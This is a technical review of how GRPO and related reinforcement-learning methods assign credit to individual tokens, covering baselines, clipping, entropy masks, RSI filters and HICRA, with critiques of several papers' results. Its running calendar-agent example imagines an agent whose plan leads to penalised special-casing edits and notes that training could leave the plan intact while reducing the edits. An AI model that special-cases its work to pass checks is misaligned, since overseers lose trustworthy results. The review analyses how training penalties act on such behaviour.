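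Enlarging the groups helps only up to a point, because a fixed number of sampled responses then covers fewer prompts. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the error is smallest at an intermediate group size. The group mean also gives a noisier gradient estimate than the best constant baseline. Han and Hu expect that constant to be above the mean in practice, because long responses have larger gradients and tend to score higher.

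Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, base their case against uniform credit mainly on the noise. They write a response's advantage as a sum of contributions, one per token. The update for each token then includes both its own contribution and those of all the other tokens, which they call aliased credit and treat as noise. In a long response, the aliased credit can vary much more than the token's own contribution.

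The calendar agent's 50% case illustrates the split. If a token's contribution is the change it makes to the expected score, plan A contributes −0.35, the edit −0.2, and declining to make the edit +0.8. In a penalised run, the plan's token gets −0.55, of which −0.2 comes from the edit. In a run where the agent declines the edit, the plan's token gets +0.45, even though the plan lowered the expected score. The aliased part, which comes from the later choice, is −0.2 in 80% of plan A runs and +0.8 in the other 20%, so it averages to zero.

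But this works only with that definition of a contribution, and the paper leaves the definition open. Someone might reasonably say that the edit did all the damage, so the plan contributes 0 and the edit −1. The "noise" on the plan's token would then include the entire reason for penalising the plan, and a method that removed the noise would not penalise the plan at all.

The paper's experiments include a control that gives each token a random weight between 0 and 1. If the weights are unrelated to the tokens, they should shrink the average update without changing its direction, and add a little noise. The results are consistent with this. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over several maths benchmarks was 51.1 with random weights and 51.3 with plain GRPO, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model both averaged 47.8. Weights based on each token's estimated influence on the answer raised the 7-billion-parameter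 model's average to 53.7. Better weights can therefore help, but this gain of 2.4 points over plain GRPO is smaller than the 6.1 points that plain GRPO had added to the model's starting score of 45.2.

### When the pushes fail to cancel within a run

An extreme test is to reward responses by coin flip, which makes the score independent of the tokens, so the average push on every token is zero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used such rewards to train checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on synthetic arithmetic problems. One checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs accounted for most of the gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of the model's development, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

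Coin flips can have this effect because each update changes the model that writes the next batch. If early flips happen to reward step-by-step answers more often, the model writes more of them. Later flips then update this changed model, and nothing returns it to its starting point. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. With random tokens alone, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. So the drift depends heavily on what the model already tends to do in a given context.

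Filler tokens in a penalty run are affected much like every token in these experiments. The expected push on them is zero, but the sum of the finite number of pushes they get is not, so training can change a habit of phrasing or formatting that is unrelated to the penalty.

Clipping may account for part of the movement under random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO's advantages average zero when the reward is a fair coin flip. It also finds that clipping provides no useful learning signal but lowers the model's entropy, making its outputs more predictable. This matters for penalties because a more predictable model samples fewer alternative plans, so in the calendar example, anything that moves plan A from 50% towards 99% also protects it from penalties.

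### Stale data, clipping and normalisation

Some features of real training change the average itself, and more samples don't fix that.

The proof assumes that the current model wrote the responses. When an older copy or a slightly different program wrote them, the ratio ρ corrects the average at each token. Han and Hu point out that the corrected average still only approximates the true gradient, because the older copy also determined which texts the tokens appear in. The approximation is good as long as the two models are close.

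A further problem appears when trainers cap or clip the ratio to prevent extreme values. The weighted gradients at a position then no longer average to zero. If their average is m, then the average push on filler is:

(V − b) × m

V is the expected score at that point in the text, and b is the baseline. After plan A in the 50% case, V − b is −0.35, so the filler there gets a systematic push only because it comes after a bad plan. Score centering restores the cancellation by subtracting m first. Han and Hu conclude that methods with limited token-level ratios need score centering, while methods with a single ratio for the whole response can rely on the group mean.

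Clipping biases the update, but removing it isn't a good alternative because training can then collapse. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports that plain REINFORCE collapsed on stale data when used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, while versions with clipping did not.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a milder effect. Filler still cancels, because the standard deviation doesn't depend on which filler word the model picked. But the division changes how much each group counts and how strongly luck affects it. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that when n₊ responses are right and n₋ are wrong, each right one gets an advantage of √(n₋/n₊), whether it came from sound reasoning or a guess. A lucky guess that is the only right answer in a group of eight gets 2.65. By the same formula, if only one run in eight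 is caught and penalized, every token in it gets −2.65, including the filler.

Dividing by the length of the response breaks the cancellation for filler that makes the response longer. Because of the length bias, padding after plan A reduces the penalty on every token, so the padding becomes more likely even if it changes nothing else.

### Does uniform credit amount to a failure?

Mishra and colleagues call uniform credit a "fundamental credit assignment failure". But they prove only that GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit when the reward comes at the end. This is true by construction, and it concerns the estimate from a single response, not the average update over many. Their own proof that baselines add no bias implies that the average update is correct.

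While training Nemotron-4B, an NVIDIA model, on the grade-school maths set GSM8K, Mishra and colleagues also recorded the gradient from each response to a prompt and stacked these into a matrix with one row per response. The matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that carry most of its weight, was about 2 for groups of two, four and eight responses. They conclude that uniform credit collapses the gradient and that extra responses add no new directions.

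The measurement doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The paper includes no comparison with token-level credit, so it doesn't show that different token weights would give a higher rank. A matrix with two rows can't have a rank above 2 under any credit scheme. For larger groups, a simpler explanation is that responses to one maths problem resemble each other, and so do their gradients. The optimiser also adds the rows together, along with gradients from other prompts, before it takes a step, so the rank of the matrix isn't the number of directions in which training can move. Larger groups did learn faster in the paper's runs.

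Their third objection concerns agents that receive a reward after every turn. GRPO subtracts the score expected at the start of the run from the total of all rewards, including those from turns already finished. At turn h, this differs from the true advantage by:

(rewards before turn h) + (expected future score at turn h) − (expected score at the start)

Mishra and colleagues call this a bias that grows with each turn. It is a bias in the advantage, but every term in it is fixed before the model chooses its action at turn h, so it acts as a baseline and adds nothing to the average gradient. The variance does grow over the run, and that can still ruin training in practice. The remedy is more samples or a better baseline, because the direction of the average update doesn't need correcting.

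The same mismatch occurs within a single response that gets one final score, the case where they describe GRPO as exact. After plan A, the expected score is −0.8, but the baseline is still −0.45. Every later token carries the difference of −0.35, which cancels over many samples for the same reason.

### Step scores hidden in a group

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a response, and people usually contrast it with a single score at the end. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that GRPO with a single final score already contains step scores whenever responses in a group begin with the same tokens.

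The proof sorts the responses into sets that share an opening. It gives the shared tokens their set's average score, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does. Where a smaller set shares a longer opening, the extra tokens get that set's average, and so on until each response is on its own. Using these step-level advantages leaves GRPO's total objective unchanged, because the advantages of, say, three responses add up to three times their average.

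This analysis assumes that the loss averages over all tokens, as in DAPO, because averaging within each response would give a shared token different weights in responses of different lengths. It also assumes that the trainer takes only one step per batch, so that clipping has no effect.

To see how often responses overlap, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems. Some responses shared an opening in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six (99.8%), and in all 1,100 groups of 36. These counts include overlaps of a single token, so the 99.8% figure makes the effect sound larger than it is. But the shared portion grew considerably during training as the model's answers became more alike.

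The theorem describes averaging within a group of responses. If three responses share an opening, the tokens in that opening get an estimate of Q based on three samples. Once a response diverges from the rest, its remaining tokens all get its own final score, which is an estimate from one sample. The average update is right in both cases, and it doesn't depend on overlap within a group because averaging also happens across batches.

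Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the hidden step scores. In their example, six responses score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth begin with the same three tokens. Those three responses average 0.33, against 0.42 for the whole group, so the shared tokens get an advantage of −0.22, which is counted three times. Training therefore makes the opening of the best response less likely. They propose λ-GRPO, which divides each token's term by the number of responses that share it, so that every distinct continuation counts once.

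It is doubtful that this is a flaw. On the evidence of the group, responses with that opening do worse than the others, and the tokens that set the best response apart still get a positive advantage. Counting the opening three times is also what the expected gradient requires, because it weights each token by how often the model picks it. Without that weighting, filler stops cancelling. Suppose ten responses share an opening with an average advantage of −0.35, and nine continue with a common word and one with a rare synonym. The pushes on the common word's logit are:

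- GRPO: 9 × (−0.35) × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.35) × (−0.9) = 0
- λ-GRPO: 1 × (−0.35) × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.35) × (−0.9) = +0.28

The common word becomes more likely under λ-GRPO even though the two words are equally good. After an opening with a positive average advantage, the rare word would become more likely instead. This may encourage useful exploration in promising contexts, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected score.

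λ-GRPO did beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, covering two small models, two KL settings and five maths benchmarks, and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps on average. The largest gap came from the Qwen-based model without a KL term, where λ-GRPO averaged 55.8 and GRPO 48.4. That model had averaged 51.8 before any of this training, so GRPO had made it worse, and part of the gap reflects a poor run on the other side. With a KL term, the averages were 57.4 and 53.9.

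## Finding which tokens the update moves, and training on those alone

Even when every token in a response has the same advantage, the update changes some tokens far more than others. As before, the gradient on the picked token's logit is 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so the logit moves in proportion to:

advantage × (1 − p)

With an advantage of 1, this is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.7 for a token with probability 0.3.

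The gap is wider in probabilities than in logits. In a choice between two tokens, a small step changes the probability p of the picked token in proportion to 2p(1 − p)², which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0002 at p = 0.99. So a penalty barely lowers the probability of a token that the model was nearly certain to write.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real GRPO training. The model improved quickly at first and then levelled off. In this second stage, an update changed the probability of more than 99% of tokens by less than 0.06. The large changes were mostly at positions where the model was uncertain.

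The factor 1 − p depends on which token the model draws as well as on the position. If the model is 99% sure of one token but draws another with a probability of 0.01, then 1 − p is 0.99 and the update is almost as large as it can be. Such draws are rare, so the average of 1 − p over all draws stays small. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this average as 1 − Σ p(v)², which is 0.02 for a 99/1 choice and 0.5 for a 50/50 choice.

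### Entropy as a ceiling on credit

The formula for token entropy is:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.056 nats, and a 50/50 choice has 0.693. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the possible tokens at a position, so it is the same whichever one the model picks.

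He and colleagues prove that entropy limits how much credit a position can carry. Suppose someone knows the final score and wants to work out which token the model picked earlier. By Bayes' rule, knowing the score multiplies the probability of token v by P(score | v) / P(score). The average logarithm of this factor is the information that the token carries about the score, and it can also be written as:

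information = H − (the uncertainty about the token that remains when the score is known)

The remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so the information can't exceed H.

In the calendar example, a penalty raises the probability that the agent had picked plan A from 50% to 89%, and the absence of a penalty lowers it to 18%. On average, 0.418 of the original 0.693 nats of uncertainty remain, so the plan carries 0.275 nats of information about the penalty. The same calculation works for the other choices in that example:

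| Choice | Probabilities | Entropy | Information about the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A or plan B | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.275 |
| Plan A or plan B | 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| Edit or no edit, after plan A | 80/20 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| "are" or "live" in the filler | 60/40 | 0.673 | 0 |

He et al. stress that a token's entropy is an upper bound on its credit, not an estimate of it. The filler word has nearly the highest entropy in the table but carries no information about the penalty. The edit's credit reaches the upper bound because the edit alone determines the score.

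The ceiling also applies only to the average. When the agent that nearly always picks plan A instead picks plan B and avoids the penalty, that choice carries 1.47 nats, about 26 times the ceiling for its position.

### Where a reasoning model is uncertain

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University, is the best-known study of token entropy in this kind of training. It measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model was roughly 99.9% sure if it was choosing between two tokens. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672.

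They call the tokens in this top fifth "forking tokens". The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly connectives, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". The tokens with the lowest were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

To test whether these positions matter, Wang and colleagues varied the temperature separately for forking tokens and for all others. A higher temperature flattens the model's probabilities, and a lower one sharpens them. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the other tokens could make the model write nonsense, and gave much worse results than raising it at the forking tokens.

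Part of this difference is unsurprising, because when the model is halfway through a word, almost any alternative is a mistake, and extra randomness there can only do harm. The test also changed how a finished model generates text, so it doesn't show which tokens the model learned from.

A second measurement compares entropy before and after training. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO, had the trained model write responses, and computed the entropy of each position under both models. Of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy under the trained model, 86.67% were also in the top 20% under the base model, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Training changed entropy mainly at positions where it was already high.

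These results suggest that ordinary training usually won't make a model uncertain about a plan if the base model is already nearly certain of it, so there would still be few alternatives for a penalty to shift the model towards. But the results come from rewarding correct maths answers, and a penalty for the plan's consequences might have a different effect.

### Training on the top fifth alone

Wang and colleagues then trained models on the forking tokens only. They kept a token's advantage if its entropy was in the top 20% of its batch and set it to 0 otherwise. The other tokens stayed in the text as context. They still divided the loss by the total number of tokens, so each kept token had the same weight as before.

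The training problems were mathematical. In this table, the first number in each pair comes from training on all tokens and the second from training on the top 20%:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six maths benchmarks | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
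| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |

On AIME 2025, the gain was 11.04 points for the largest model, 4.79 for the middle one and 0.83 for the smallest. Wang and colleagues see a trend with model size and suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from more exploration. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 11 points is about three more problems solved each time the model takes the test.

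Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the bottom 80% alone did much worse, even though this used four times as many tokens. Keeping 10% or 50% of the tokens instead of 20% made little difference to that model. For the two larger models, going from 20% to 10% lowered accuracy slightly, while going to 100% lowered it a lot. The paper's explanation for the gains is exploration, because keeping 20% also maintained the highest overall entropy during most of training.

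On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the versions of the largest model trained on the top 10% or 20% of tokens also beat the version trained on all tokens, although the training data was mostly maths.

The evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak. The Llama-3.1-8B base model solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. After that, training on the top 20% of tokens still beat training on all tokens, but the researchers call this result less convincing because both versions scored so low on AIME 2024.

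### Do these tokens carry most of the learning signal?

Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all the improvement in reasoning, but they measured final accuracy, not how much of the learning came from each token.

The 1 − p factor explains part of the result. Tokens that the model was 99.9% sure of contribute almost nothing to the average gradient, so dropping them should do little harm. The factor doesn't explain why dropping them would help. One possible reason is that they add noise. Another is that AdamW scales its steps to the size of the gradients, so removing some of the gradient can increase the effect of the rest.

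A token's probability can still change when the token is dropped from the loss. All positions share parameters, so training on "however" can also change the probabilities of word endings, numbers and tool calls. The experiment therefore shows which tokens are enough to train on, but it doesn't show which tokens' probabilities change.

Longer responses further complicate the comparison. Average length rose by 24% for the largest model, 61% for the middle one and 37% for the smallest. Longer reasoning often improves accuracy on hard maths problems, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison at equal length. When they raised the response length limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training the largest model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5 to 68.1.

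Three other groups have since used training on the top 20% as a baseline for their own methods. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, tested it on two larger models. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, tested it on three smaller ones, and He and colleagues on two. These are the average scores on each group's own set of maths benchmarks:

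| Source | Model | All tokens | Top 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, eight steps per batch | Qwen2.5-32B | 51.48 | 51.49 | +0.01 |
| Huang and colleagues, on-policy | Qwen2.5-32B | 48.56 | 50.73 | +2.17 |
| Huang and colleagues, eight steps per batch | Qwen3-14B | 56.16 | 55.88 | −0.28 |
| Huang and colleagues, on-policy | Qwen3-14B | 57.43 | 57.51 | +0.08 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.2 | 47.9 | +0.7 |
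| He and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.1 | 53.7 | −1.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | +0.83 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | −0.67 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | −0.51 |

He and colleagues use DAPO as the baseline that trains on all tokens. For the eight-step runs, that baseline is training with DAPO's raised clipping limit, and for the rest it is GRPO. "On-policy" means that the model being updated wrote the responses.

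The average difference is about 0.1 points. This supports the finding that a model can learn about as well from a fifth of its tokens, but it mostly doesn't support the large gains. How the gain changes with model size is also unclear, since the 32-billion-parameter model gained two points in one setting and nothing in the other.

The most direct comparison is on Qwen3-14B, which Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained on the same set of problems. Wang and colleagues found an average gain of 3 points, while Huang and colleagues found almost none. One difference is the limit on response length, which was 20,480 tokens for Wang and colleagues and 8,192 for Huang and colleagues. In the study with the longer limit, the model trained on forking tokens wrote 12,060 tokens on average for AIME 2025, so a limit of 8,192 would have cut off many such responses during training.

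Response lengths in the other tests fit this explanation. When Lv and colleagues trained on the top 20% of tokens, responses became slightly shorter at all three model sizes, and accuracy changed by less than a point. But longer responses don't guarantee a gain. Wang and colleagues' smallest model wrote 37% more and improved by only half a point.

### What the mask would do to a penalty

None of these experiments penalised a plan, but the calendar example shows what the mask would do. With a threshold of 0.672, as in the Qwen3-8B sample, it would keep the 50/50 plan, which has an entropy of 0.693, and the filler word, at 0.673. It would drop the edit, at 0.500, even though the edit decides the score.

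A choice between two tokens passes this threshold only if neither has a probability much above 60%. If the agent picked plan A in 70% of its runs, the entropy would be 0.611, too low for the plan to get a direct update. Without the mask, the average push on a plan at 70% is still 84% as strong as at 50%. The mask would therefore stop penalising the plan long before it becomes entrenched.

Real positions usually have more than two plausible tokens, so the entropy can be high even when one token dominates. The threshold also changes from batch to batch. Even so, a trainer who wants to make a plan rarer can't assume that the mask keeps its tokens.

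The mask is probably less of a problem for plans that take several tokens to write. After "the quickest route is to", the next word may determine the plan, with the rest of the phrase following almost automatically. Training on that word alone could then be enough to make the whole phrase rarer.

The choice of threshold also affects penalties. He and colleagues found that wrong answers contain more high-entropy tokens than right ones, so a single threshold for the whole batch keeps a larger share of the tokens in wrong answers and gives penalties more influence. *EARL* (2025), which trains models to write code for hardware design, instead sets a threshold within each response, because typical entropy varies between prompts. Each response then keeps the same share of its tokens.

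### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The top-20% mask applies to right and wrong answers alike. He and colleagues tested the two separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 40,000 maths problems, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each run updated only one of four kinds of token: those with above-average or below-average entropy, in right or wrong answers. About a quarter of the tokens had above-average entropy.

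They ran each version twice for 120 steps and tested it on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per problem. One measure was average accuracy, and the other was pass@32, the share of problems that the model solved at least once:

| Tokens that got an update | What happened |
|---|---|
| High entropy, right answers | Average accuracy and pass@32 both kept rising |
| Low entropy, right answers | Took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy, trailed by 12% on pass@32, and entropy collapsed |
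| High entropy, wrong answers | Converged about 1.5 times as fast as low-entropy tokens in wrong answers, and reached higher average accuracy |
| Low entropy, wrong answers | Improved on both measures, but more slowly and by less |

With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on low-entropy tokens in right answers did worse than the model before training. Training had made it repeat the solutions it was already likely to produce and find fewer others.

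He and colleagues explain that, for wrong answers, penalising high-entropy tokens helps more because the probability they lose can go to several plausible alternatives. Tokens the model is confident about are often correct syntax or routine steps, so penalising them mostly adds noise.

But training on only the low-entropy tokens in wrong answers still improved the model. Some of these tokens may be rare slips, where the model drew an unlikely token at a position it usually gets right. The token's probability p is then small, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the penalty has a large effect on that token. The update could also affect other positions, because they share the same parameters. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it didn't equalise the number of tokens or the total size of the updates between runs.

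The paper's method, HAPO, uses these results to adjust the advantage instead of dropping tokens. It increases the advantage's magnitude at positions with above-average entropy and decreases it at the others, without changing the sign. With the paper's settings, the change is at most 10%.

HAPO averaged 48.6 on six benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 47.2 for DAPO and 43.8 for GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 57.0, 55.1 and 53.9, respectively. These gains over DAPO are small, and they depend on how strongly HAPO adjusts the advantage. When He and colleagues raised that setting from 0.1 to 1, the larger model averaged 48.0, 48.6, 47.3, 47.8, 47.1 and 47.6. The averages show no clear trend after the second value, which suggests that differences of about half a point may be noise.

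Another method in the same comparison, EntroAdv, adds an entropy bonus to the advantage in both right and wrong answers. This weakens the penalty on a penalised token at uncertain positions, while HAPO strengthens it. EntroAdv averaged 47.9 and 56.3 on the two models, less than a point behind HAPO on each, so accuracy on maths problems gives little reason to prefer either way of treating penalties.

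*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) trains on all the tokens instead of masking some out, so tokens the model predicts confidently still get a direct update. It uses entropy to separate tokens that carry logic from those that carry knowledge, then trains both kinds together under different constraints. The aim is to preserve what the base model knows while allowing more exploration in its reasoning.

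### What else high entropy can mark

A model can be sure of what to say next but uncertain how to word it. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of a position where entropy is high because the model could write either "company" or "company's", a choice that doesn't affect the reasoning.

One proposed test is more direct. It takes the highest-entropy positions in a response, swaps in other likely tokens, and has the model write several continuations from each. A position counts as a fork only if enough of the continuations end in a different answer. When the task was to decide whether two numbers in a financial report refer to the same fact, forks included the choice between "2024" and "2023" and between "different" and "consistent".

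This test would remove the filler word from the calendar example, since the agent is equally likely to make the edit after "are" and after "live". But it wouldn't find an entrenched plan, because it only covers positions with high entropy. Replacing plan A, which the agent picks 99% of the time, with plan B would change the outcome in most runs, but the test might never include that swap.

Huang and colleagues make a related objection. At the first step of GRPO training on Qwen3-14B, they compared the 1% of tokens highest in entropy with the 1% lowest in probability. The high-entropy tokens were mostly function words, mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times", and formatting symbols such as line breaks. Words that change the direction of the reasoning, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", were common in the low-probability group.

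This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' list of connectives, because the two groups measured different things. Wang and colleagues ranked words by their average entropy in the output of a finished reasoning model. Huang and colleagues showed the most frequent words among individual high-entropy tokens from a base model, which favours words and symbols that are common everywhere. A word like "wait" can have a high average entropy and still make up a small share of all high-entropy tokens.

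Deng and colleagues' results are also mixed. When they sorted tokens by type, numbers and mathematical symbols were slightly more common among the tokens that changed most (a proportion of 0.039) than phrases for planning and checking, such as "First, I will" and "Let's check" (0.034). Connectives such as "therefore" were the least common (0.031).

### Early and late tokens

Plans usually come early in a response, so high entropy may not indicate the same thing throughout. Deng and colleagues found that entropy is high at the beginning, lower in the middle and high again at the end. They replaced high-entropy tokens with the most likely alternative and had the model continue from both the original and the changed text. Replacements in the first fifth of a response changed final-answer accuracy considerably, while replacements in the last fifth barely changed it.

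This suggests that early uncertainty often reflects a real choice of approach, while late uncertainty is more often about how to finish. Deng and colleagues increased the size of the advantage, for right and wrong answers alike, by a bonus that depended on a token's position. A bonus that favoured late tokens gave higher accuracy than one that favoured early tokens or no bonus, which is surprising if early tokens are often where the model chooses its approach.

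The comparison may be unfair because the two runs may have differed in the total size of the bonus as well as its placement. The bonus was a sigmoid function of the token's relative position, with the sign of the position reversed for the early version. If relative position runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the late bonus rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and the early one falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the late bonus is at least as large at every position. Responses also averaged 1,146 tokens with the late bonus and 904 with the early one, so length may again explain part of the difference.

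Even if training on late tokens is better for accuracy, those tokens aren't necessarily the right place for a penalty. A method can raise accuracy by making the last steps more reliable without changing the choice of approach. The calendar agent, for example, could plan to special-case just as often but make fewer special-casing edits.

### Protecting rare tokens, or removing them

Rare tokens get the largest individual updates, because their probability p is small and 1 − p is therefore close to 1. Huang and colleagues argue that these updates gradually remove useful rare tokens. Words like "wait" often appear in wrong answers, where each one gets nearly the full penalty. Under plain GRPO, these words increasingly appeared only where the model already gave them high probability, so they no longer led to new lines of reasoning.

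Lp-Reg adds a term that keeps the probability of certain tokens from falling towards zero. The term applies to a token only if its response has a negative advantage and the token's probability is among the lowest 1% or so in the batch but above a floor. The floor excludes tokens that make no sense in context, such as "cost" or "fine" in the middle of a derivation. On Qwen3-14B, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17, compared with 57.51 for training on the top 20%.

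Training collapsed when Huang and colleagues removed the floor, so some rare tokens do harm. When they applied the same protection to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, accuracy didn't improve, and entropy spiked briefly and then collapsed. Low probability therefore worked better than high entropy, at least for deciding which tokens to shield from penalties.

Lv and colleagues start from a similar tension. Training at uncertain positions seems to help, but earlier work warned that low-probability tokens can dominate the updates and make training unstable. Uncertain positions are also where the model most often draws low-probability tokens. They combine the two measures in one number, the relative surprisal index (RSI):

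RSI = 1 + log p / H

The average RSI over all possible tokens at a position is zero. The RSI is close to 1 for a token to which the model gave a high probability, and strongly negative for a token whose probability was low even given the model's uncertainty. Lv and colleagues update only tokens with an RSI between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, depending on the model.

This raised the average score over GRPO by 2.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.3 for the 3-billion one and 2.2 for the 7-billion one. But each figure comes from whichever of the three upper limits worked best for that model. With an upper limit of 0.9 for all three models, the gains were 0.5, 3.3 and 0.1 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the lower limit eliminated the gain, and removing the upper limit reduced it to 0.6 points.

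Unlike an entropy mask, this filter can also stop updates to filler from cancelling on average. Entropy depends only on the text before the token, so an entropy mask keeps or drops all the options at a position together, and the updates still cancel. RSI depends on which token the model picks, so the filter can keep one option and drop another.

The same problem may explain why a simpler filter tested by Lv and colleagues did worse than plain GRPO. The filter kept only tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and it lowered the score at all three model sizes, by 0.8, 2.4 and 2.9 points.

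The RSI filter could be especially damaging when a plan is entrenched. If the calendar agent picks plan A 99% of the time, plan A has an RSI of 0.82 and plan B has one of −81. With limits of −6 and 0.9, the filter keeps plan A and drops plan B. Nearly all of the push against plan A came from the rare plan B runs, so dropping them shrinks the average gradient on plan A's logit from −0.007 to −0.00007. With an upper limit of 0.8, the filter drops both plans, and the choice between them gets no direct push. When there are two plans, the lower limit starts to remove the less common one once its probability falls to about 10%.

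## Weighting planning, reasoning and action tokens differently

High entropy marks positions where the model could write several things, whether or not the choice matters. Another group of methods sorts tokens by function, such as setting a direction, carrying out a calculation or calling a tool, and gives each kind its own weight. Work on maths problems has favoured extra weight for planning. But in one prominent result on agents, small agents succeeded more often when training reduced the weight on all their reasoning, including plans, and concentrated on their actions. A penalty meant to make a plan rarer would act more strongly on the plan's tokens under the first approach and more weakly under the second.

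### A list of planning phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA) in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. To identify which tokens belong to a plan, they first build a list of planning phrases.

They take a large collection of correct solutions and extract every sequence of three to five words. A sentence-embedding model turns each sequence into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups those with similar meanings, such as "let's try a different angle" and "let's explore a different possibility". They then count how many solutions contain at least one phrase from each cluster, and keep the top 20% of clusters. This is meant to select planning language, which can be reused across problems, unlike a phrase about a particular triangle. They count every token inside a selected phrase as a planning token and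 call every other token, including formatting, an execution token.

The published list fits this description only loosely, since it includes single words such as "so", "but" and "now", and phrases that only restate the question, such as "the problem states". When Wang and colleagues dropped a random 30% of the list, their training curves barely changed. So no particular entry matters much, but this result doesn't show that the entries steer the reasoning.

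Wang and colleagues used this list to follow several models through training, and report two overlapping phases. First, the model becomes more certain of its execution tokens as it gets reliable at arithmetic and formatting. Then its planning phrases become more varied, while its responses get longer and its accuracy rises. They also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in failed attempts, and found that planning mistakes fell more than other mistakes. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models. The Llama-3.1-8B base model never reached the second phase, and its performance stagnated and then got worse.

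This evidence is suggestive but mostly correlational. A longer response with more backtracking will tend to contain more kinds of planning phrase, regardless of what made it more accurate.

### How HICRA changes the advantage

HICRA leaves execution tokens alone and changes the advantage A of each planning token to:

A + 0.2 × |A|

Plans in good responses get extra credit, so an advantage of +1 becomes +1.2. Plans in bad responses get a smaller penalty, so an advantage of −1 becomes −0.8. Wang and colleagues do this to keep the model trying different strategies.

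These are some of the scores with GRPO and then with HICRA. The last column averages the paper's six maths benchmarks:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 → 73.1 | 60.0 → 65.1 | 72.7 → 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 → 31.0 | 23.8 → 27.6 | 44.6 → 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 22.5 → 23.0 |

The gains on Qwen3 are fairly consistent. Llama's scores rose on four benchmarks and fell on two, and its average barely changed. On a fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, HICRA's scores are identical to those of another training recipe on four of the six benchmarks, so that row of the results table may contain a copying error.

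An outside test also gives HICRA modest support. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) compared several ways of weighting tokens on geometry problems. HICRA scored 24.3, slightly above a model with only supervised training, while a method that emphasises high-entropy tokens scored 17.6, below that model. The paper's own method, designed for geometry, scored 31.7.

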